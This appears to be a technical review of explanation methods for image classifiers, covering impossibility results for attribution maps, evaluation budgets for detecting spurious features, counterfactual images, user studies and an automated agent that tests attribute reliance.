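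When $x$ is below −0.25, only lowering it works, so the score must be negative. When $x$ is above 0.25, only raising it works, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be 0 somewhere in between, where the user could succeed by moving either way but the score indicates no direction. The gradient, $2x$, is 0 at $x=0$, when the person and the background are equally bright. Fokkema and colleagues show a rejected photograph for which the gradient methods score every pixel 0, although darkening the background would have fixed the problem.

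This result also depends on how users read the scores. If they took 0 to mean "raise $x$", the gradient would give them good advice at every point. But the advice would then switch from "lower" to "raise" at 0, so the reading, rather than the map, would fail to be robust.

The conflict also arises for explanations that aren't heatmaps, such as those that show the nearest input the model would accept. These always provide recourse when it is possible, but they can't always vary continuously with the input. If the model rejects everything inside a circle, for example, every point on the circle is equally near the centre. Whichever point the explanation shows for the centre, some inputs close to the centre will have very different explanations.

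Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary idea, giving the user a set of attributions. In the contrast example, the set would contain "lower $x$" on the left, both options in the middle and "raise $x$" on the right. No user would receive an attribution of zero or advice that fails. The set meets only a weaker form of continuity, because the second option still appears suddenly at −0.25 and the first disappears at 0.25. They also show that a single attribution can be continuous and give advice that works if the accepted inputs form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier. Few neural networks are likely to meet that condition.

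### Good approximations in one neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods can all be seen as fitting a linear model $g$ to the original model $f$ around an input:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

The neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ determines which altered inputs count, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits on them. The eight methods include LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but not Grad-CAM. The gradient uses a neighbourhood that shrinks to the input. Integrated Gradients uses its whole path from the baseline, so its scores can be uninformative about small changes to the photograph.

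Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if no linear model fits $f$ everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. The smallest worst-case error that any candidate can achieve is

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_x\ell(f,g,0,x).$$

The chosen explanation is one of the candidates, so its error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ at some input. The explanation fails in any neighbourhood containing that input.

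For example, take $f(x)=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and allow straight lines with a constant term. The best line, $x-\tfrac18$, is still off by up to ⅛. The tangent at ½ explains small changes from that point well, with an error of at most 0.01 within 0.1 of it, but explains large changes poorly, with an error of ¼ at 0 and 1.

The bad neighbourhood in the theorem can be far from the image of interest, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails near that image. Han and colleagues conclude that users should specify the neighbourhood before looking for the best explanation. The theorem still identifies a limit of the format, because one weight per feature describes a linear model. Any linear model with a constant term differs from AND by at least ¼ on at least one of the four on/off patterns. Adding a weight for the pair reduces the error to zero, but the explanation then has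 more than one number per feature.

### Rebuilding attribution without completeness

If completeness were the only problem, dropping it and keeping the format should help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau do this, keeping only linearity. They first choose scores for the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They then approximate a general model as a weighted sum of these box models and add up the scores with the same weights.

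For two inputs between 0 and 1, one natural choice gives a pixel a score only if its value lies within the box. They scale that score by the box's width in the other direction, because a wide range there makes the first pixel's condition more decisive. As the boxes become smaller, the scores become

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1f(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1f(x,x_2)\,dx.$$

Each score is therefore the average output when one pixel stays fixed and the other varies. At $(1,1)$, each pixel scores ½ for AND, 1 for OR and ¾ for the mean, so the scores distinguish these three classifiers, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients could not do with a black baseline.

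But it creates other collisions. The additive model $(x_1+x_2)/2-\tfrac14$ gets the same scores as $x_1x_2$, namely $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$, at every input, so even a complete collection of maps from this method could not show which model's pixels interact. The method also gives every pixel a score of 1 when the classifier always outputs 1, because it no longer requires irrelevant features to score 0. Other scores for the boxes recover several existing methods, so the framework makes it easier to design a map for a particular purpose, but it does not remove the limit on how many independent questions the scores can be used to answer.

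### Limits that do not depend on heatmaps

Some recent results apply to explanations in other formats too. Günther and colleagues compare two sets of models: those that share the original model's output on the input, and the smaller set that also share its explanation. The explanation is informative if

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels at $n$ points. Ruling out a few models is not enough if the remaining ones can fit random labels just as well.

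Gradients fail this test when the model can contain small, steep wiggles. The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Its gradient at a point correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in $x$ but gives almost no information about the effect of a larger one. SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution to an additive model, but it can also fail the test if each one-feature function can be a decision tree of any depth.

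Günther and colleagues study tabular data, and their analysis also covers counterfactual explanations, which show an input that the model would classify differently. These too are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. Günther and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to explaining an arbitrarily complex model at a single point, whatever form the explanation takes.

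For models with a known limit on their slopes, a gradient becomes informative if the developer also guarantees how quickly it can change within a given distance of the input. This works like the limit on curvature that makes the gradient's sign reliable for small changes, but it only has to hold within that distance. The map still has one number per pixel, and the guarantee adds two numbers for the whole image, the maximum rate of change and the distance.

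*The Attribution Impossibility* is about using a single feature ranking to explain several models. It includes a version of its proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check confirms the logic, but not that equally good image classifiers rely on features differently, as the proof assumes. The impossibility also disappears if each model can have its own map, so the paper does not show that one score per pixel is too little to explain a single model.

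The table compares these results. "Axioms" means requirements that people place on the scores, such as completeness.

| Result | Methods covered | Question asked | Format or axioms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressiveness argument | All, if higher means more important | Which property or relation mattered? | Format, under the usual reading |
| Limit on linear questions | Methods whose scores add when models add | Can the scores answer more than $p$ independent linear questions? | Format, given linearity |
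| Bilodeau and colleagues | Complete and linear methods | How does the output respond to changes in a feature near the input? | Axioms, with a baseline outside the window |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | All, with continuous encodings or the sum rule | Can a map be complete and constant within each linear region? | They blame the format; under the sum rule, the axioms conflict |
| Fokkema and colleagues | All single attributions, including counterfactual changes | Which way should the user change the input? | Both: one arrow and the demand for continuity |
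| Han and colleagues | Eight methods that fit linear models | Does the explanation also fit in other neighbourhoods? | Format, when the model is not linear |
| Taimeskhanov and Garreau | Methods that meet the usual axioms, on smooth models | How far can the scores differ from gradient times distance? | Axioms |
| Günther and colleagues | Gradients, SHAP and some other formats | Does the explanation narrow down what the model could be? | Neither: the possible models are too varied |
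| *The Attribution Impossibility* | One ranking shared by several models | Can it be right about all of them? | Axioms: the ranking must stay the same across models |

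## What can answer the questions the scores leave open?

Anyone who can run a classifier can answer many of these questions directly by changing the image and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues found the true answers in their own experiment this way, and they also proved how many evaluations of the model a user needs for a guarantee.

### How many evaluations does a guarantee take?

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the search for a spurious feature. Subtract a constant so that the output on the original image is 0. The feature's value may rise by up to $\delta$, the user cares about effects of at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. The test picks $n$ values at random from the range, runs the model on each, and concludes that the model relies on the feature if any output is above 0. The theorem gives

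$$\text{Spec}=1,\qquad \text{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

Specificity is perfect because a model that ignores the feature outputs 0 every time. For sensitivity, suppose the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature. The output falls at a rate of at most $L$, so it stays above 0 for every value within $\varepsilon/L$ of that one. This interval is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, and a random value lands in it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. The test fails only if all $n$ random values fall outside the interval.

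With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, each value has a 40% chance of landing in the interval, and five evaluations give a sensitivity of $1-0.6^5\approx0.92$. Complete and linear scores cannot match this even when the user knows $L$, because the impossibility proof does not require models with steep slopes.

The proof does not account for effects that peak at the end of the range. The function $\max(0,t-0.04)$ reaches 0.01 at $t=0.05$ but is above 0 only in the last fifth of the range, so five random values detect it 67% of the time. For a single feature, choosing the values deliberately solves the problem. The output starts at 0 and cannot reach 0.01 until $t$ is at least 0.01, so every possible peak lies between 0.01 and 0.05. Every point in that interval is less than 0.01 from 0.015, 0.03 or 0.045, so evaluating the function at those three values always detects the effect.

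The main weakness in practice is that users rarely know $L$ for a trained network. If $L$ is 10 instead of 1, five random values give a sensitivity of only 18%, and reaching 90% takes 57 values.

The cost grows much faster when the user asks about several features at once. For $p$ features, the formula in the appendix is

$$\text{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\Big)^n.$$

The output may change only when all $p$ features have roughly the right values at the same time. With ten pixels and the same numbers as before, a random combination succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues report a sensitivity of over 90% with roughly 20,000 evaluations, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. If the effect peaks where all ten pixels are at the end of their range, the probability falls to $0.2^{10}$, and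 reaching 90% takes about 22 million evaluations.

Choosing the combinations more cleverly cannot prevent this growth. The appendix also proves a limit for any way of selecting them, even one that sees the gradients and chooses each combination in the light of earlier outputs:

$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1+n\,\Big\lfloor\frac{L\delta}{2\varepsilon}\Big\rfloor^{-p}.$$

In the example, $L\delta/(2\varepsilon)$ is 2.5, which rounds down to 2. For a 300-pixel watermark, raising the sum from 1 (random guessing) to 1.9 would therefore take more than $10^{90}$ evaluations.

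That figure allows for a network that reacts only to one narrow range of combinations of 300 pixel values. Few trained networks are likely to behave like this, and removing a watermark will often be enough to show that a network relies on it. But no feasible number of evaluations can rule out an effect somewhere in the region without the assumption that the network doesn't behave this way.

### One attribute instead of many pixels

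A user who suspects a watermark seldom wants to know about every pattern its pixels could form. Suppose an editing program $G$ can fade the watermark, with $a=0$ for no mark and $a=1$ for a fully visible one. The classifier's output then depends on a single number,

$$g(a)=f(G(x,a)),$$

and the guarantee for one feature applies however many pixels the mark covers. $L$ now limits how fast the output changes as the mark fades.

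The same approach works on the earlier toy examples. Turning the red patch green distinguishes the model that detects red from the one that measures brightness, and moving the second dot to the far end of the row distinguishes the model that detects neighbouring dots from the one that detects any two dots. When two attributes may act together, the outputs for four images (with neither, each alone, and both) show whether they combine like AND or like OR. Testing every combination of five attributes with two settings each takes only 32 images.

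The answer covers only the changes the user tried, so a network that doesn't react to the watermark's opacity may still react to its position.

The editor must also change one thing at a time. Two4Two, the generator of abstract animals, can do this exactly, because it draws each image from a list of attribute values. Photographs have no such list, so a user needs a generative model to edit them. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text prompt does not specify which properties cause which others, so the model relies on correlations in its training data, and even a minor edit can bring unwanted changes. If an editor also makes a face look younger when it adds a smile, a change in the classifier's output could be due to either the smile or the younger appearance.

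Direct testing has another limitation, which is that someone has to think of the attribute first.

### Images that show what would have to change

To make a counterfactual image, a search finds a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's answer. The user can then see what changed instead of guessing which property mattered. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an example with photographs of faces. To turn the answer "not smiling" into "smiling", the search did not change the mouth but made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier may have relied on the watermark. A heatmap could have highlighted the same place, but the edited image also shows that the watermark's opacity matters and that increasing it moves the answer towards "smiling".

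The paper calls this a "false" counterfactual because a watermark has nothing to do with smiling, but it may still describe the classifier correctly. A single image also shows only one way to change the answer, and the same classifier may respond to the mouth as well. The paper therefore argues for a varied set of counterfactuals for each photograph, which together reveal all the features that matter.

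An explanation that can express the answer may still fail to convey it. Sixt and colleagues tested this on 240 people with the Two4Two classifier, whose reliance on each attribute they had already measured. They assigned 80 people to each of three kinds of explanation and gave every group the same number of images, 50:

- The first group saw a plain grid of images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's output and labelled from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.
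- The second group saw rows of counterfactual images, in which an animal changed step by step as the output moved from one class towards the other.
- The third group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's internal features, each illustrated by example images with the relevant regions highlighted.

The counterfactuals did not need a separate generator because the classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards. It turns an image into features $\varphi(x)$ and computes its output as $w^\top\varphi(x)+b$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the features raises the output by a known amount, $\alpha\,w^\top w$, and running the network backwards produces the matching image:

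$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big).$$

Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system. They earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. After Sixt and colleagues had excluded people whose written reasons showed that they had copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task, 71 remained in the grid group, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

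| Attribute (correct answer) | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs' position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, neither type of explanation did significantly better than the grid, which requires only the classifier's outputs. The counterfactual group scored 3.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.441), though a study of this size could also miss a modest advantage. Counterfactuals helped people recognise the legs and the colour but made them worse at dismissing the background. These comparisons by attribute were not in the researchers' preregistered plan, so they are weaker evidence than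 the overall result.

The background errors show how a faithful image can mislead. The background colour shifted slightly along the rows of counterfactuals. Of the 21 people who noticed, twelve concluded that it mattered and nine thought the shift was too small to count. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate each attribute's value and found that the background changed by an average of 0.045 along a row, compared with 0.662 for the legs, 0.624 for block shape and 0.440 for colour. The people who called the background relevant weren't entirely wrong, since changing it did sometimes flip the classifier's prediction, though not in a consistent direction.

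Despite its high score, the grid could suggest that a classifier uses a feature it ignores. In the training data, cubic blocks went with one leg position and round blocks with the other. If the grid's random samples followed the same pattern, block shape would correlate with the output even for a classifier that ignored shape. This may be why people in the grid group recognised shape far more often than colour (93.0% against 59.2%), although the classifier relied more on colour. Many participants also expected every image to fit a hypothesis, and most of those who did missed the colour bias, which was only a tendency.

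The concept group did worse than the 50% expected from random answers, and answering "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. This may be partly because the particular concepts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the classifier's output, which gave even a careful reader little evidence to use. Participants also struggled to see how a highlighted region could show that an attribute mattered. One noted that the highlighting always covered at least the entire animal, when highlighting only the legs and the ends of the spine would have shown that the legs' position was relevant.

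No group saw attribution maps. The concept images had highlighted regions, but these marked where a concept appeared and gave no scores for the classifier's decision.

### Newer tests with known answers

Researchers have since tried to automate both guessing an attribute and testing it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this using a multimodal language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program can run the classifier, look up the images that produce its strongest responses, generate new images and edit existing ones. It proposes an attribute, tests it and describes its conclusion in words, for instance that a bird detector responds more strongly to birds on a beach.

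The program then checks its conclusion on new images. A second copy of the language model writes prompts for two varied sets of pictures, one with the attribute and one without it, and an image generator draws them. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets do not differ enough, the program looks for the reason and starts again. In one run it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. In the new pictures, the highest scores seemed to come from a child playing with the bear, so the program revised its hypothesis. It can repeat this cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

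To test the program against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with 18 types of reliance, including reliance on colour, material, background and the apparent gender of a person. Each classifier combines an object detector with a condition detector. If the condition holds, the classifier returns the object detector's score, and otherwise it reduces that score by a set factor. The program's descriptions improved as it checked and revised them, and they were significantly better than descriptions from versions without this step.

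This is a more direct test than deleting highlighted pixels, because the researchers chose the attribute that is the correct answer. It is also easy in some respects, because each classifier has one planted rule that fits in a short phrase, whereas a trained network may rely weakly on many attributes, some with no obvious name. The program can find only attributes that its language model proposes and its image generator can draw. Li and colleagues also applied it to networks in general use. The program reported that a version of CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, which detects objects in traffic scenes, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Nobody knows the true answers for those networks, so only the program's own experiments support these findings.

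Readers also have to understand a correct description in words. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a system that writes reports on what a classifier relies on, and tests whether readers understand them. Its developers trained a classifier with and without a planted gender bias, showed 100 online workers reports on both versions, and asked them to judge from the reports whether bias was present. Comparing two reports is easier than judging a single report on a single classifier, as most users have to do.

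Many studies of counterfactual images use measures that don't involve a known answer. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which edits images to change a predicted number such as a person's age, measures whether the prediction changed as intended (validity), whether the image looks real (realism) and whether the edit was small (sparsity). An image could do well on all three even if viewers misread which change mattered, as some did with the background in the Two4Two study.

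Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) point out in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that ordinary maps often look the same whether a network has classified a bird correctly or not. When a network misclassifies a Laysan albatross as a frigatebird, for example, the map marks the bird, just as it does when the classification is correct. Their method finds the part of the misclassified image that contributes most to the output and replaces it with the most similar useful part from 20 correctly classified images. It repeats this until the network gives the right answer, or stops after 100 replacements. It then maps the parts that supported the wrong answer and the parts that corrected it.

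This narrows the explanation from a whole bird to a part like its head or wing, but doesn't show whether the wing's shape or colour was responsible. The replacements also happen in the network's last convolutional layer, so the combined features may not correspond to any real picture. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps on 500 images from standard datasets by blurring pixels in order of their scores. That tests whether the marked parts matter to the network, but not whether the method has found the cause of the error.

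### Fixing the question before choosing the map

A map can also be more useful if its maker first decides which question it should answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) sorts these questions in two ways. A question may be about one answer alone ("Why husky?") or contrast it with another ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It may also concern a single class, such as "husky", or a group, such as all dogs.

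Most attribution methods can produce all of these maps, because a user only has to apply them to a different output. If $f_A$ is the network's output for class $A$, and $\mathcal G_A$ and $\mathcal G_B$ are groups of classes, the outputs are:

| Question | Output to explain |
| --- | --- |
| Why a sports car? | $f_A$ |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | $f_A-f_B$ |
| Why a car? | $\sum_{c\in\mathcal G_A}f_c$ |
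| Why a car and not a truck? | $\sum_{c\in\mathcal G_A}f_c-\sum_{c\in\mathcal G_B}f_c$ |

Suppose a dog's outline scores 0.5 for both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while its fur scores 0.5 for "husky" and 0.1 for "shih-tzu". The ordinary map for "husky" marks the outline and fur equally. The contrasting map gives the outline 0 and the fur 0.4, so someone comparing the two breeds can see that only the fur favors "husky" over "shih-tzu".

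For gradients, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the contrasting map is one ordinary map minus the other, because the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. It therefore adds no information to the two ordinary maps. It still does not show whether the fur's colour or its length mattered, and the random-guessing theorem applies to $f_A-f_B$ as it does to $f_A$.

Elisha and colleagues also propose a measure for each type of question. For a contrast between two classes, they black out the highest-scoring 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarise the gap between the two probabilities:

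$$\text{CCS}=\text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big].$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels removed, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, Grad-CAM scored 22.64, SHAP 15.91 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. A method that three of the paper's four authors had helped develop scored best, at 25.07.

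These figures are hard to interpret. $A$ is the network's first choice and $B$ its second, and the map should mark the evidence for $B$ over $A$. As printed, the measure does not subtract the gap that existed before any pixels were blacked out, so a map of irrelevant pixels could score well by leaving a large gap intact. The paper also concludes that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because scores for questions like "Why a car?" reach about 46 and those for "Why a sports car and not other cars?" only about 5. But the measures average different quantities. The measure for "Why a car?" averages the fall in probability over at least five classes, whose probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average cannot exceed 0.2. A score of 46 must be on a scale that the formula doesn't include.

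Starting from the question is a sound approach regardless of these measures, and Bilodeau and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their theorem. The approach also applies when choosing between a map and another kind of explanation.

A map is often the best choice for questions about location. Occlusion is itself a direct test, and with 196 patches it takes only 197 evaluations, including one for the original image. The gradient takes even less computation because it needs only one backward pass through the network. Neither method requires an image generator or a list of attributes, and a user with no hypothesis yet can use either to choose a region to edit.

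| Question | Suitable form of explanation | What it needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which places affect the output? | Attribution map: occlusion for removal, gradient for tiny changes | A stated change, such as blanking to grey | The network reacts to the blank patch itself, or another region makes up for the missing one |
| Which places favour this class over that one? | Contrasting attribution map | A named alternative class | It does not show which property of the place mattered |
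| Does this attribute matter? | Edits that vary only this attribute | A named attribute and a precise editor | The editor changes something else, or the tested values miss a narrow effect |
| Which attributes might matter? | Varied counterfactual images, or a program that proposes and tests attributes | An image generator, and a language model for the program | Viewers misread side effects, or the search misses an attribute |
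| Which learned concepts contributed? | One map for each concept, with example images | Access to the network's internal features | The examples share several properties, or people cannot interpret them |
| How do two regions combine? | Outputs with neither, each alone and both, or interaction scores | A way to remove each region | Removal does not test their arrangement, and the number of combinations grows quickly |
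| Did the absence of something matter? | Inserting it, or maps computed on images that contain it | A guess at what is missing | The inserted object adds evidence for another class |
| What should someone change to get another result? | A counterfactual limited to possible changes, checked on the model | A list of changes the person can make | Similar people may get very different advice |
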